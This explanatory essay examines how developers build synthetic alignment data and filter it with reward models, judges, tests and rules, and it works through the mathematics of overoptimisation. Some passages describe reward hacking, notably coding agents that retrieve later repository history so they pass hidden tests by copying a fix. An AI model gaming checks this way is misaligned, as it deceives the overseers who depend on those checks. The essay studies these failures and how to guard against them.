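A developer can get almost all of its labels from models and still spend most of its labelling budget on people. At Lambert's 2026 prices for preference labels, the 10,000 human-rated samples in HelpSteer2 would cost at least $10,000, and model labels for the other 450,000 pairs would cost less than $4,500. People would supply about 2% of the labels but account for more than two-thirds of the labelling cost. This estimate is only illustrative, because it applies 2026 prices to 2024 data and leaves out the cost of generating the responses.

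### What developers disclose

More recent reports tend to name the models that wrote each kind of data instead of giving a single figure for the synthetic share. In its October 2026 report on Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA says that SFT "consists mostly of synthetic data" but gives no percentage. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Kimi K3 wrote the solutions to maths and science problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs, and GLM-5.2 solved programming problems. The new chat responses came from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. All of these are open-weight models from other developers. For Nemotron-4, by contrast, NVIDIA switched from an outside generator to its own assistant after one round.

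The volume of data has also grown since 2023, when Alpaca had about 10 million tokens. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, released earlier in 2026, NVIDIA ran SFT in two stages, packing many examples into each long training sequence. The first stage used 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens, and the second used 19,200 sequences of 515,000. Together they have room for about 70 billion tokens, including prompts, tool output and any repeats.

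Most of that growth is in tasks whose answers a program can check. Maths and programming make up 92% of the six datasets listed above, and safety makes up 1.7%. Only 45,000 of the 135,000 safety samples are English originals, and the rest are machine translations of those originals into six languages. Models wrote the safety responses as well, following a policy that NVIDIA had assigned to each prompt. Synthetic data thus dominates the safety data as well as the maths and code, but readers can infer very little about the safety data from the headline volume.

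The size of a public dataset is also a poor guide to how much of it a developer used. OpenResearcher, the source of the web research sessions, has more than 97,000 of them. NVIDIA kept about 21,700. A licence check unrelated to quality removed the rest, more than three-quarters of the total, because their sources were not cleared for commercial use.

Once released, a synthetic dataset can become a large part of another developer's training data. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (August 2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model whose SFT data came primarily from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. The company added data it had collected or generated itself, including corrected versions of decisions that an early version of its model had got wrong. Its description of the SFT data doesn't give the size or the share that is synthetic. But much of what Motif 3 learned to imitate must have come from the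 generators NVIDIA chose, including any faults that NVIDIA's gates let through.

A research team from the AI company PleIAs and several universities went further and removed the separate alignment stage. *It's All Training* (September 2026) describes how the team trained models entirely on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens, with no SFT or reinforcement learning afterwards. To build the corpus, the team started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some recipes and other documents. It fine-tuned one small model to write questions about each passage and another to write the reasoning and the answer. In about 20% of the question-and-answer data, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so the same data trains the model on facts and on when not to answer.

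The resulting models are small. The largest has 13 billion parameters and uses about one billion of them per token. The models trail Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after training on far fewer tokens. This is good evidence that a wholly synthetic corpus can produce a working small assistant, but not that the method would work for a frontier model. People still wrote the source articles. The seed passages contain about 80 million tokens, so the generators produced roughly a thousand synthetic tokens for every human one.

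The table sets these disclosures beside those for Nemotron-4, with the newest first.

| Source and date | Disclosed size | Prompts | Responses | Labels and grading | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5, October 2026 | Sizes for some parts, such as 14,169 video-analysis sessions | Models, programming contests, earlier problem sets | Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Gemma models | Programs, model judges, a generative reward model | SFT "mostly" synthetic |
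| *It's All Training*, September 2026 | Almost 80 billion tokens | A fine-tuned model, working from Wikipedia | Fine-tuned models | No preference labels | Fully synthetic |
| Motif Technologies, August 2026 | None for SFT | Mostly NVIDIA's datasets | Mostly NVIDIA's datasets | Programs and model judges | None for SFT |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 7.8 million examples in six datasets | Contest sites, chatbot users, data vendors, models | DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, GLM, MiniMax and Qwen models | Programs, model judges, a generative reward model | Described by dataset |
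| NVIDIA, Nemotron-4, June 2024 | 1.46 million examples, with possible overlap | Models, chatbot users, maths datasets | Mixtral and NVIDIA's own models | Reward model, model judges, known answers | Over 98% synthetic |

### Where people still contribute

Developers still pay for human work, but they use it more selectively. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on research questions that each take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Models then produced the search sessions used for SFT, so a count of responses would not show the vendors' contribution. NVIDIA may have divided the work this way because models could carry out long searches but could not reliably invent questions that needed them.

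A count of synthetic data can similarly miss human preferences. NVIDIA trained a separate version of Nemotron 3.5 Super, called the alignment teacher, to chat well and match human preferences. The training data included "newly collected preference data". NVIDIA does not say who supplied it, but given the aim, it probably came from people. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, graded the teacher's responses.

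The released model then learned from this teacher and several others. It wrote its own responses, and the relevant teacher supplied the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of this process and 30% in the second. No person labelled anything at this stage, but human preferences still influenced the result through two intermediate models.

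Nemotron-4 used a simpler version of the same chain. Its reward model learned from about 10,000 human-rated samples and then helped label up to 450,000 pairs. The 2% human share understates the annotators' influence, because their ratings also affected most of the other labels. Any systematic mistake they made would have spread to those labels too.

The companies with the most capable closed models disclose much less. *It's All Training* reports that many frontier laboratories have used state-of-the-art models to help build internal datasets, none of which is public. No closed developer is known to have published what share of its alignment data is synthetic, how many human comparisons it buys, or how much it spends on them. Lambert observes that leading laboratories treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, which may be one reason they don't publish these figures. The developers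 missing from the table may therefore use more human preference data than those in it.

### How far synthetic data dominates

The evidence that most alignment data is synthetic is strongest for responses. In the SFT data that NVIDIA describes for 2026, models wrote nearly all the responses the student model is trained to imitate, across maths, code, chat, tool use and safety. The evidence on preference labels is thinner and rests mainly on Nemotron-4. The claim is unproven for prompts, because people wrote a large share of the programming problems and an unknown share of the chat questions.

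The five cases in the table are not all independent. Three are NVIDIA's, and a fourth developer built its SFT corpus mainly from NVIDIA's datasets. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in synthetic data, because it sells the processors that generate it and promoted the Nemotron-4 models as tools for producing more. This is no reason to doubt its numbers, especially as it has released much of the data for others to inspect, but its mix may not be typical. Closed laboratories probably rely on synthetic responses too, since these have largely replaced human ones in SFT, but their mix of human and model preference labels is unknown.

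Among developers that disclose their methods, people now influence the student model mostly through the choice of prompts, the instructions given to generators, and the gates. As people write less of the data themselves, its quality depends more on whether the gates keep the right samples.

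## How filtering changes a dataset

Filtering moves a dataset towards what the check scores highly, because removing low-scoring examples raises the average score. The argument for relying on a gate starts from this effect. Mathematics can help work out how far the data moves and what else changes with it. It also explains why a stricter gate can make the data worse, and how filtering responses can end up determining which prompts remain.

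### How far the data moves

For a given prompt, the generator has some probability p(y) of writing the response y. A threshold filter removes every response whose score r(y) is below a cut-off t and leaves the rest, which now make up the whole dataset:

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/a & \text{if } r(y) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a is the acceptance rate. If a is 10%, each accepted response's share of the dataset grows tenfold. Accepted responses keep their proportions relative to each other, so if the generator writes ten barely acceptable responses for every excellent one, the filtered dataset has the same ratio.

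The standard measure of how much a distribution has changed is KL divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over samples from the new distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new distribution concentrates on responses that used to be rare. After a threshold filter, q/p equals 1/a for every kept response, so the average is simple:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{threshold}} = -\ln a$$

An acceptance rate of 50% gives a divergence of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 10% gives 2.30. The formula doesn't depend on what the score measures. A broken filter that kept the worst tenth of the data would also give 2.30 nats, so the divergence measures how strictly a gate selects, not whether it selects well.

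Best-of-n favours high scores more gradually. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the generator's output that scores below it. A response of rank u wins only if the other n − 1 all rank lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies its frequency by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

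Many papers gave the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model as exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better answer, which roughly doubles that answer's frequency, so the divergence is only about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when every individual response is very improbable, as is the case for long answers, but it can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

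Best-of-16 keeps one response in sixteen. A threshold filter with the same acceptance rate shifts the data further, to 2.77 nats from the original distribution, because it can keep three responses from one batch of sixteen and none from the next, while best-of-16 must keep one from every batch, however weak. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold filter raises their mean by 1.97 standard deviations and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77.

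### Weighting and ranking instead of discarding

Reward-weighted training keeps every response but multiplies its training loss by exp(r/β), so high-scoring responses count for more. The constant β controls how much more. Beirami and colleagues point out that the same exponential weighting describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It also reaches any given mean score with the smallest possible KL divergence. The table compares three ways of raising the mean score by about the same amount when scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations.

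| Method | Rise in mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 1.755 | 2.30 nats |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.84 nats |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.57 | 1.755 | 1.54 nats |

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, tried both filtering and weighting on an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters. They rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then either dropped samples that scored 0 or below or weighted every sample with β = 5. If the scores were roughly normal, the filter kept half the data and raised the mean score by 0.80, while the weights raised it by only 0.2. The experiment therefore compared a moderate filter with a very mild reweighting.

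The researchers ranked the filtered model's answers as more helpful than those of the SFT model it started from, and ranked the weighted model's answers last. But GPT-4 gave the filtered model an average score of 6.05, below the SFT model's 6.45.

Ranking a preference pair discards neither response, so the set of responses stays unchanged. The chosen responses are a best-of-2 sample. Their mean score is 0.56 standard deviations above the generator's average, with a divergence of at most 0.19 nats, and the rejected responses average 0.56 below. This selection is mild, but training can push the student much further because DPO and similar methods keep widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

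Filtering limits how much more common a rare behaviour can become in a single pass. A threshold filter that accepts a fraction a of responses can make a response at most 1/a times as common as before, and best-of-n can make it at most n times as common. If a behaviour appears in one response in 100,000, one pass through a filter with 10% acceptance can raise that to at most one in 10,000. Exponential weighting has no such limit, even in one pass, unless the scores have an upper bound. Repeated rounds of generating and filtering can multiply the increase.

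### Traits that rise with the score

Developers filter on a score because they expect it to track quality. Suppose that score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of ρ. A response that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in quality. The same rule applies to every other trait that correlates with the score:

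$$\text{mean shift in trait} = \rho \times \text{mean shift in score}$$

Keeping the top-scoring 10% of responses raises the mean score by 1.755 standard deviations. If quality has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, mean quality rises by 0.88 standard deviations. If flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, filtering also raises mean flattery by 0.53 standard deviations, which the developer didn't want. If the most flattering 5% of the generator's responses were objectionable, about 12% of the kept responses would be.

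A stricter cut-off raises quality and flattery together, always in a ratio of 5 to 3. To change the ratio, the developer has to change the score, for example by subtracting points for the unwanted trait, as NVIDIA's recommended formula does for verbosity. This requires knowing about the trait and being able to measure it. The correlations in this example are invented, though researchers have measured several biases of this kind in real reward models.

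A score is also only a loose guide to the quality of an individual response. In the model, when the correlation is 0.5, about 16% of the responses in the top tenth by score are worse than the generator's average response.

The score exaggerates the improvement, too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the score as true quality X plus independent noise Z. When both are normal, the part of any rise in the score that reflects real quality is:

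$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction of the score increase that is real equals ρ², so a correlation ρ of 0.5 means only a quarter of the increase is real. A developer who treated the whole increase in the filtered data's scores as real would overestimate the gain by a factor of four.

### When a stricter gate stops helping

In tests at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually stops rising as the filter gets stricter, whereas the normal model predicts that it keeps rising. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then selected responses with the proxies.

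As n grew, the gold reward of best-of-n responses first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in reward weighting). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

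Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the gold reward can decline slowly after its peak. If the peak came at n = 100, the gold reward would, under the formula, return to its starting level only at about n = 5 million, far beyond what the researchers tested. The best-of-32 selection in RAFT has a divergence of at most 2.50 nats, compared with about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Overoptimisation is therefore a bigger danger for a weak reward model or a very strict gate than for a decent reward model choosing among a few dozen responses.

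Gao's averages also hide a lot of noise in individual results. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the smallest samples gave poor answers and best-of-10 found "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a lower gold score. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was about potholes and had a higher gold score than the sponge, so the gold reward model was also flawed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

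### Why the curve turns down

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general way to see when selection backfires. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at rank u. The average quality after selection is then an average of Q that gives extra weight to the top ranks:

$$V_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du, \qquad V_{\text{threshold}} = \frac{1}{a}\int_{1-a}^1 Q(u)\, du$$

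The formula for best-of-n is theirs, and the one for a threshold filter follows in the same way. If Q keeps rising up to u = 1, stricter selection always helps. If Q falls near u = 1 because the highest-scoring responses are worse, stricter selection can eventually make the selected responses worse. At n = 64, half the winners come from roughly the top 1% of responses, so a fault in the reward model confined to that 1% matters a great deal, even though it would barely affect the model's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark.

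Errors that are larger for bad responses than for good ones can cause such a bend. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions with right and wrong answers, where each group has normally distributed scores. Even if correct answers score higher on average, wrong ones will eventually win when their scores are more spread out. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

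$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose that correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Then n* is about 23. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.2 instead, it would be about 270,000. A small difference in spread, which developers rarely measure, can decide whether overoptimisation is an immediate problem or an irrelevant one.

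A threshold filter behaves similarly. The table uses the same distributions, with a standard deviation of 1.4 for wrong answers, and assumes that half of the generator's answers are correct.

| Cut-off | Acceptance rate | Share of kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 67% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 68% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 59% |
| 3.5 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 39% |

The filter works best when it keeps about a quarter of the answers. A cut-off of 3.5 removes more than 99% of the data without any gain, and a cut-off of 4 leaves data that is worse than the unfiltered data.

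Selecting outputs with a proxy reward can lower the true reward, either immediately or after an initial gain. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy overrates two bad outputs that are initially rare. Best-of-n selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the overrated outputs are selected more often. When a different proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls as soon as selection begins.

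### How often this happens in practice

Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following. Across 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is reassuring for mild selection but provides little evidence about stricter gates, because 32 responses are too few to test selection at n = 1,000.

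They also had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in two maths datasets, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, accuracy did not fall significantly from its peak for any of them, even at n = 256. When they received only the answer, one failed clearly on the harder dataset, where accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The top 1% of answers went from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate. The failure disappeared when the researchers kept a place for the question in the input but masked its text, so the unfamiliar input format may have contributed more to the failure than the missing information.

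A developer can check for this problem with a sample of responses whose quality is known. Gui and colleagues recommend subtracting the average quality of all responses from that of the top-ranked ones. For a single prompt, this difference equals the gain in average quality from a threshold filter that keeps only those top-ranked responses. They estimate the difference on half the data, use it to decide whether to limit n, and test the decision on the other half.

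Better reward models raise the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M used to train each proxy from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the largest gain in gold reward at any n up to 8,192. The gain grew with the square root of ln M, which increases by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy nearly as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The pattern was similar for best-of-n and exponential weighting, and it persisted when about a third of the labels had random errors.

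Their theory also suggests how strictly to select. The divergence should grow in proportion to ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, because a smaller divergence leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, this means n can grow at most about as fast as some power of M. The theory does not give a specific n for a specific reward model, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

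Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, similarly rises and then falls when a student trains directly on preference pairs. Correcting for response length did not prevent the fall.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How well the highest scores reflect quality depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. If that distribution has a heavy tail, very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution, and the highest scores come mostly from these errors rather than from exceptional responses.

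Suppose each response's score is its quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but a fault unrelated to quality adds 10 points to one score in 1,000. If a filter keeps the top 10% of responses, only 1% of those kept have faulty scores, and average quality rises by about 1.2 standard deviations. If it keeps the top 1%, 10% of those kept have faulty scores, but average quality still rises by about 1.7 standard deviations. If it keeps the top 0.2%, half have faulty scores. At 0.1%, almost all do, so the gain in quality disappears. Reading the highest-scoring responses would expose this fault quickly, while a random sample from the whole dataset would probably miss it.

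Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as quality V plus an independent error X and ask what happens to the average quality of responses that score above t:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t]$$

If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the limit is the unfiltered average of V, so an extremely strict filter is no better than no filter. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, the limit is infinite and stricter filtering keeps helping.

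Gui and colleagues simulated how strict a filter must be before quality starts to fall. With heavy-tailed errors, quality began to fall before n = 512 at every correlation between score and quality that they tested, though later when the correlation was higher. With somewhat lighter tails, quality had not clearly begun to fall by n = 512, although in theory it must eventually.

Kwa's team examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. This suggests light-tailed errors, although the team could not observe the errors directly. Both reward models are also small and old by current standards.

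Even when a reward model's errors have light tails, strict filtering can fail to raise average quality if the errors depend on quality. In one of Kwa's examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses perfectly except those within one standard deviation of average quality, where it adds normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of the kept responses returns to that of the unfiltered ones, because a very high score is more likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error than from an exceptional one. Kwa and colleagues think such a dependence explains the overoptimisation Gao observed.

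Selection is still safer than reinforcement learning in one respect. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a model trained with reinforcement learning can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying close to the original model, by very rarely producing an extremely overrated response. Best-of-n selection cannot do this, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average score under best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of ln n.

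### A shared threshold also selects prompts

Developers often apply one threshold to a whole dataset, which changes the mix of prompts as well as the mix of responses. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and responses pass 80% of the time on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones. Out of 100 responses to each kind, the filter keeps 80 for easy prompts and 40 for hard ones, so the share of easy prompts rises from half to two thirds.

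A stricter threshold makes the imbalance worse. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of prompt, raising the cut-off by one standard deviation changes the mix to 81:19, and raising it by two changes it to 91:9. The student then trains least on the requests where it probably needs the most practice. Some developers filter prompts deliberately, for example by the score of each prompt's worst response, but a shared threshold filters them as a side effect.

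This would happen even with a perfect reward model, because answers to hard questions are worse on average. A reward model trained on comparisons has another problem, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when all the scores for a prompt shift by a constant. Such a shift doesn't affect which response best-of-n picks, but it can completely change which responses pass a threshold. Suppose three responses to one prompt score 1, 2 and 3, and three responses to another score 4, 5 and 6. A threshold of 3.5 keeps every response to the second prompt and none to the first. Subtracting 3 from the second prompt's scores would make the two sets of scores identical, and no comparison in the training data could show which version is right.

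A trained network scores all prompts with the same weights, so its scores may well be roughly comparable across prompts, but the loss doesn't ensure this. Hu and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons and then filtered at a single threshold. They also rescaled the scores across the whole dataset, but this shifts every prompt by the same amount and cannot correct differences between prompts. A developer using a shared threshold therefore needs separate evidence that scores are comparable, such as people's absolute ratings of responses to many different prompts.

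Best-of-n avoids both problems by keeping the best response to each prompt, which preserves the mix of prompts. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used it to produce fine-tuning data for Llama 2. But if all sixteen responses to a hard question are wrong, the best of them still goes into the dataset. Adding a threshold afterwards would remove such answers, but it would again favor some prompts over others.

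NVIDIA had direct evidence that its prompts differed in difficulty, since Mixtral's answers scored lower on real users' prompts than on synthetic ones. Training the reward model on fixed-scale ratings doesn't make hard prompts easier. The company did not report how its threshold changed the mix of prompts.

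## Rule-based checks and model judges

A rule-based check applies the same criterion to every prompt. If the criterion is matching a known answer, a pass means the same thing for an easy problem as for a hard one, whereas a reward model's score of 3 may not. But the criterion is narrow, and the check ignores everything else. Model judges can assess much more, though their verdicts, like a reward model's scores, are predictions and can be wrong.

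| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer agrees with the reference | Whether the reference is right and the reasoning sound |
| Syntax validator | The text follows the grammar of the language | Whether it runs or does the task |
| Compilation | The code turns into a program | Whether the program does the task |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
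| Format verifier | The response meets a stated formal requirement | Whether the content is any good |
| Majority vote | The generator gives this answer most often | Whether the answer is right |
| Safety classifier | The response does not resemble what the classifier learned to flag | Unfamiliar kinds of harm, and needless refusals |
| Model judge | A model accepted the sample under the criteria in its prompt | Whether it applied them correctly |
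| Generative reward model | A model predicts that people would rate this response higher | Whether the prediction is right, and whether people's ratings match what the developer wants |

### Final answers and the reasoning behind them

A program can easily compare a number with the known solution to a maths problem. Free-form answers are harder to check, because "0.5", "one half" and "50%" may all be correct. For the video-analysis data in Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used a program to compare structured answers. For free-form answers, it asked the model that had written them whether they meant the same as the reference, and required a stated confidence of at least 0.90. The model generates this confidence score too, and NVIDIA doesn't report how often the model's verdicts were right.

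NVIDIA also used a judge to match answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. One of the specialised teachers that Ultra learned from covered maths, science and code. To train this teacher, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve 95,164 maths problems, with and without a Python tool. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then compared each solution with the reference answer. It accepted 545,431 solutions, an average of 5.7 per problem. NVIDIA does not disclose how many solutions DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

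Comparing two answers is much easier than grading an essay, but a small error rate still matters when the generator is usually wrong. Suppose a model judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. If the generator is right 90% of the time, 99.8% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right only 10% of the time, the figure drops to 84%. The same judge therefore produces cleaner data on easy problems than on hard ones.

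Even a perfect comparison of final answers leaves the reasoning unchecked. If a generator can work out 10% of a set of hard four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets 32.5% right, and guesses account for 69% of the answers that pass. If it could work out 90% of the questions, guesses would account for less than 3%. SFT then trains the student to imitate whatever reasoning came before those lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are rarer when the answer is a number, but two mistakes can still cancel out, and a generator may recall the answer to a well-known problem and write a justification around it.

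Proofs have no final answer to match. NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write proofs for 5,751 problems, along with assessments of proofs and checks on those assessments. It kept the 82,737 samples that followed the requested structure and did not reach the length limit. It describes no test of whether the proofs were valid. Even an expert may struggle to check a long machine-written proof. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a former gold medallist graded a smaller NVIDIA model's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For one geometry problem they used a model grader instead, because a person would have found all the intermediate steps hard to verify.

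DeepSeek used a similar combination of rules and judgement to filter training data for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The model's SFT set had roughly 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 involved reasoning. For these, DeepSeek drew several responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. It used fixed rules where they could decide correctness, and elsewhere had DeepSeek-V3 compare the response with a reference answer. It also discarded reasoning that was hard to read, for example because it mixed languages. The remaining 200,000 samples covered tasks such as writing and translation, most of which have no single correct answer.

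### From valid code to correct code

Syntax validators, compilers and unit tests are successively stronger checks on code, and developers don't always use the strongest. For the same Ultra teacher, NVIDIA collected about 18,000 competitive programming problems, had DeepSeek-V4 write ten solutions to each, and kept every solution that compiled, even though a program that compiles can still print the wrong answer. NVIDIA does not explain why it checked only for compilation. It later used test cases when training another teacher on contest problems with reinforcement learning, so it may have relied on that stage to correct errors introduced by the SFT data.

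Yang and colleagues collected about 165,000 coding prompts and had GPT-OSS-120B answer them. If a prompt came with test cases, they kept only responses whose code passed them. If it didn't, they generally kept the response with the longer reasoning, assuming it was more thorough. The training set therefore contained both tested and untested responses.

Tests also vary in strength. A program that fails on 1% of possible inputs passes 50 randomly chosen tests 61% of the time, and one that fails on 5% passes them 8% of the time. Well-designed tests use awkward inputs and catch more faults than random ones, but they still cover only a sample of a program's behaviour.

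The strictest gate in the Nemotron 3 family applies to GPU code. NVIDIA compiled each candidate, compared its numerical output with a reference program's, and measured its speed, then kept the fastest of the correct candidates. Selecting for speed can also favor programs that skip work the correctness tests don't require.

Some checks on code look at how a model reached its result. For Ultra's software engineering data, models worked through real bug reports in a code repository, and NVIDIA found that many sessions completed the task in ways it did not want a student to copy. It excluded sessions according to fixed signals, which included:

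- commands that could fetch code from elsewhere or recover deleted history
- endless cycles of editing and testing
- long exploration with hardly any editing
- debugging statements left in the final code
- edits that the model never tested

These rules cover bad habits that a test of the final program cannot detect, but only those that somebody has already noticed and described. The first signal guards against cheating. The correct fix for an old bug is often in the repository's later history, so a model with access to that history could pass every hidden test by copying the fix. For reinforcement learning on similar tasks, NVIDIA deleted the later history from the test environment and blocked the network routes a model could use to retrieve it.

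Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by computing the answer first. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes filling question templates with data from long collections of records and running database queries to get the answers. These answers are correct unless the template or the query is faulty.

### Formats and phrases

A format verifier checks requirements such as a word limit or a valid data structure, but a response can meet these without being useful. So NVIDIA used two gates on the instruction-following data for its smallest Nemotron 3 model. A program first checked that every turn of the conversation met its stated requirements, and a model judge then removed responses that followed them only superficially.

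Yang and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning on instructions that a program could check, using only a format verifier. Instruction following improved, but they found that such training can lower results on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a model judge estimates which response people would prefer. They put this stage first so that later training on preferences could make up the loss. Training on a dataset chosen only for format would probably have a similar but weaker effect.

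A sample can also lose its correct formatting before it reaches a gate. When NVIDIA translated English training examples for *Nemotron 3 Super*, the translated answers often no longer matched the format their prompts asked for. In early tests, models trained on this data followed instructions less well. NVIDIA added a small model to repair the formatting after translation.

Rules can also filter out some political slant. NVIDIA found that some of the models generating synthetic data for its smallest Nemotron 3 model occasionally wrote from the viewpoint of a particular country or party, so it removed every sample that matched patterns such as "our values" or "our nation". Such a filter takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it misses the same slant in other words and may remove a harmless sentence about a family's values.

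### Agreement between attempts

Majority voting is useful when there is no reference answer. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA joined related documents into texts of up to 512,000 tokens and had a model write questions that required at least four to seven steps of retrieval or reasoning. NVIDIA then generated eight independent answers to each question and grouped equivalent answers by exact match or with a model judge. It kept the answer with the shortest reasoning in the largest group.

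The vote helps if the generator is usually right. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being correct and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, at least five of the eight attempts agree in 86% of cases, and 93% of these majorities are correct. But if the question invites a misreading and only 40% of attempts are right, just 23% of the majorities are correct, so the vote produces worse data than picking one attempt at random. Voting reinforces such shared mistakes, but if the wrong attempts gave many different answers, the correct one could win with far less than half the votes.

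Keeping the shortest reasoning favours concise solutions, but it may discard attempts in which the generator checked its work. In other NVIDIA pipelines, Yang and colleagues kept longer reasoning for untested code, and NVIDIA discarded reasoning responses below 5,000 tokens for Nemotron 3.5. The two approaches can be compatible, because a majority already supports the answer to a long-document question, while there is no other evidence that untested code is correct. None of these accounts includes an experiment on whether the length rule improved the student.

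NVIDIA also used repeated attempts to select tasks by difficulty. Its customer-service data came from simulations in which models played both the customer and the agent. NVIDIA ran each scenario 16 times, used a model judge to determine which runs succeeded, and dropped scenarios in which all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed. It trained on successful runs from the remaining scenarios. The final set had 279,116 conversations.

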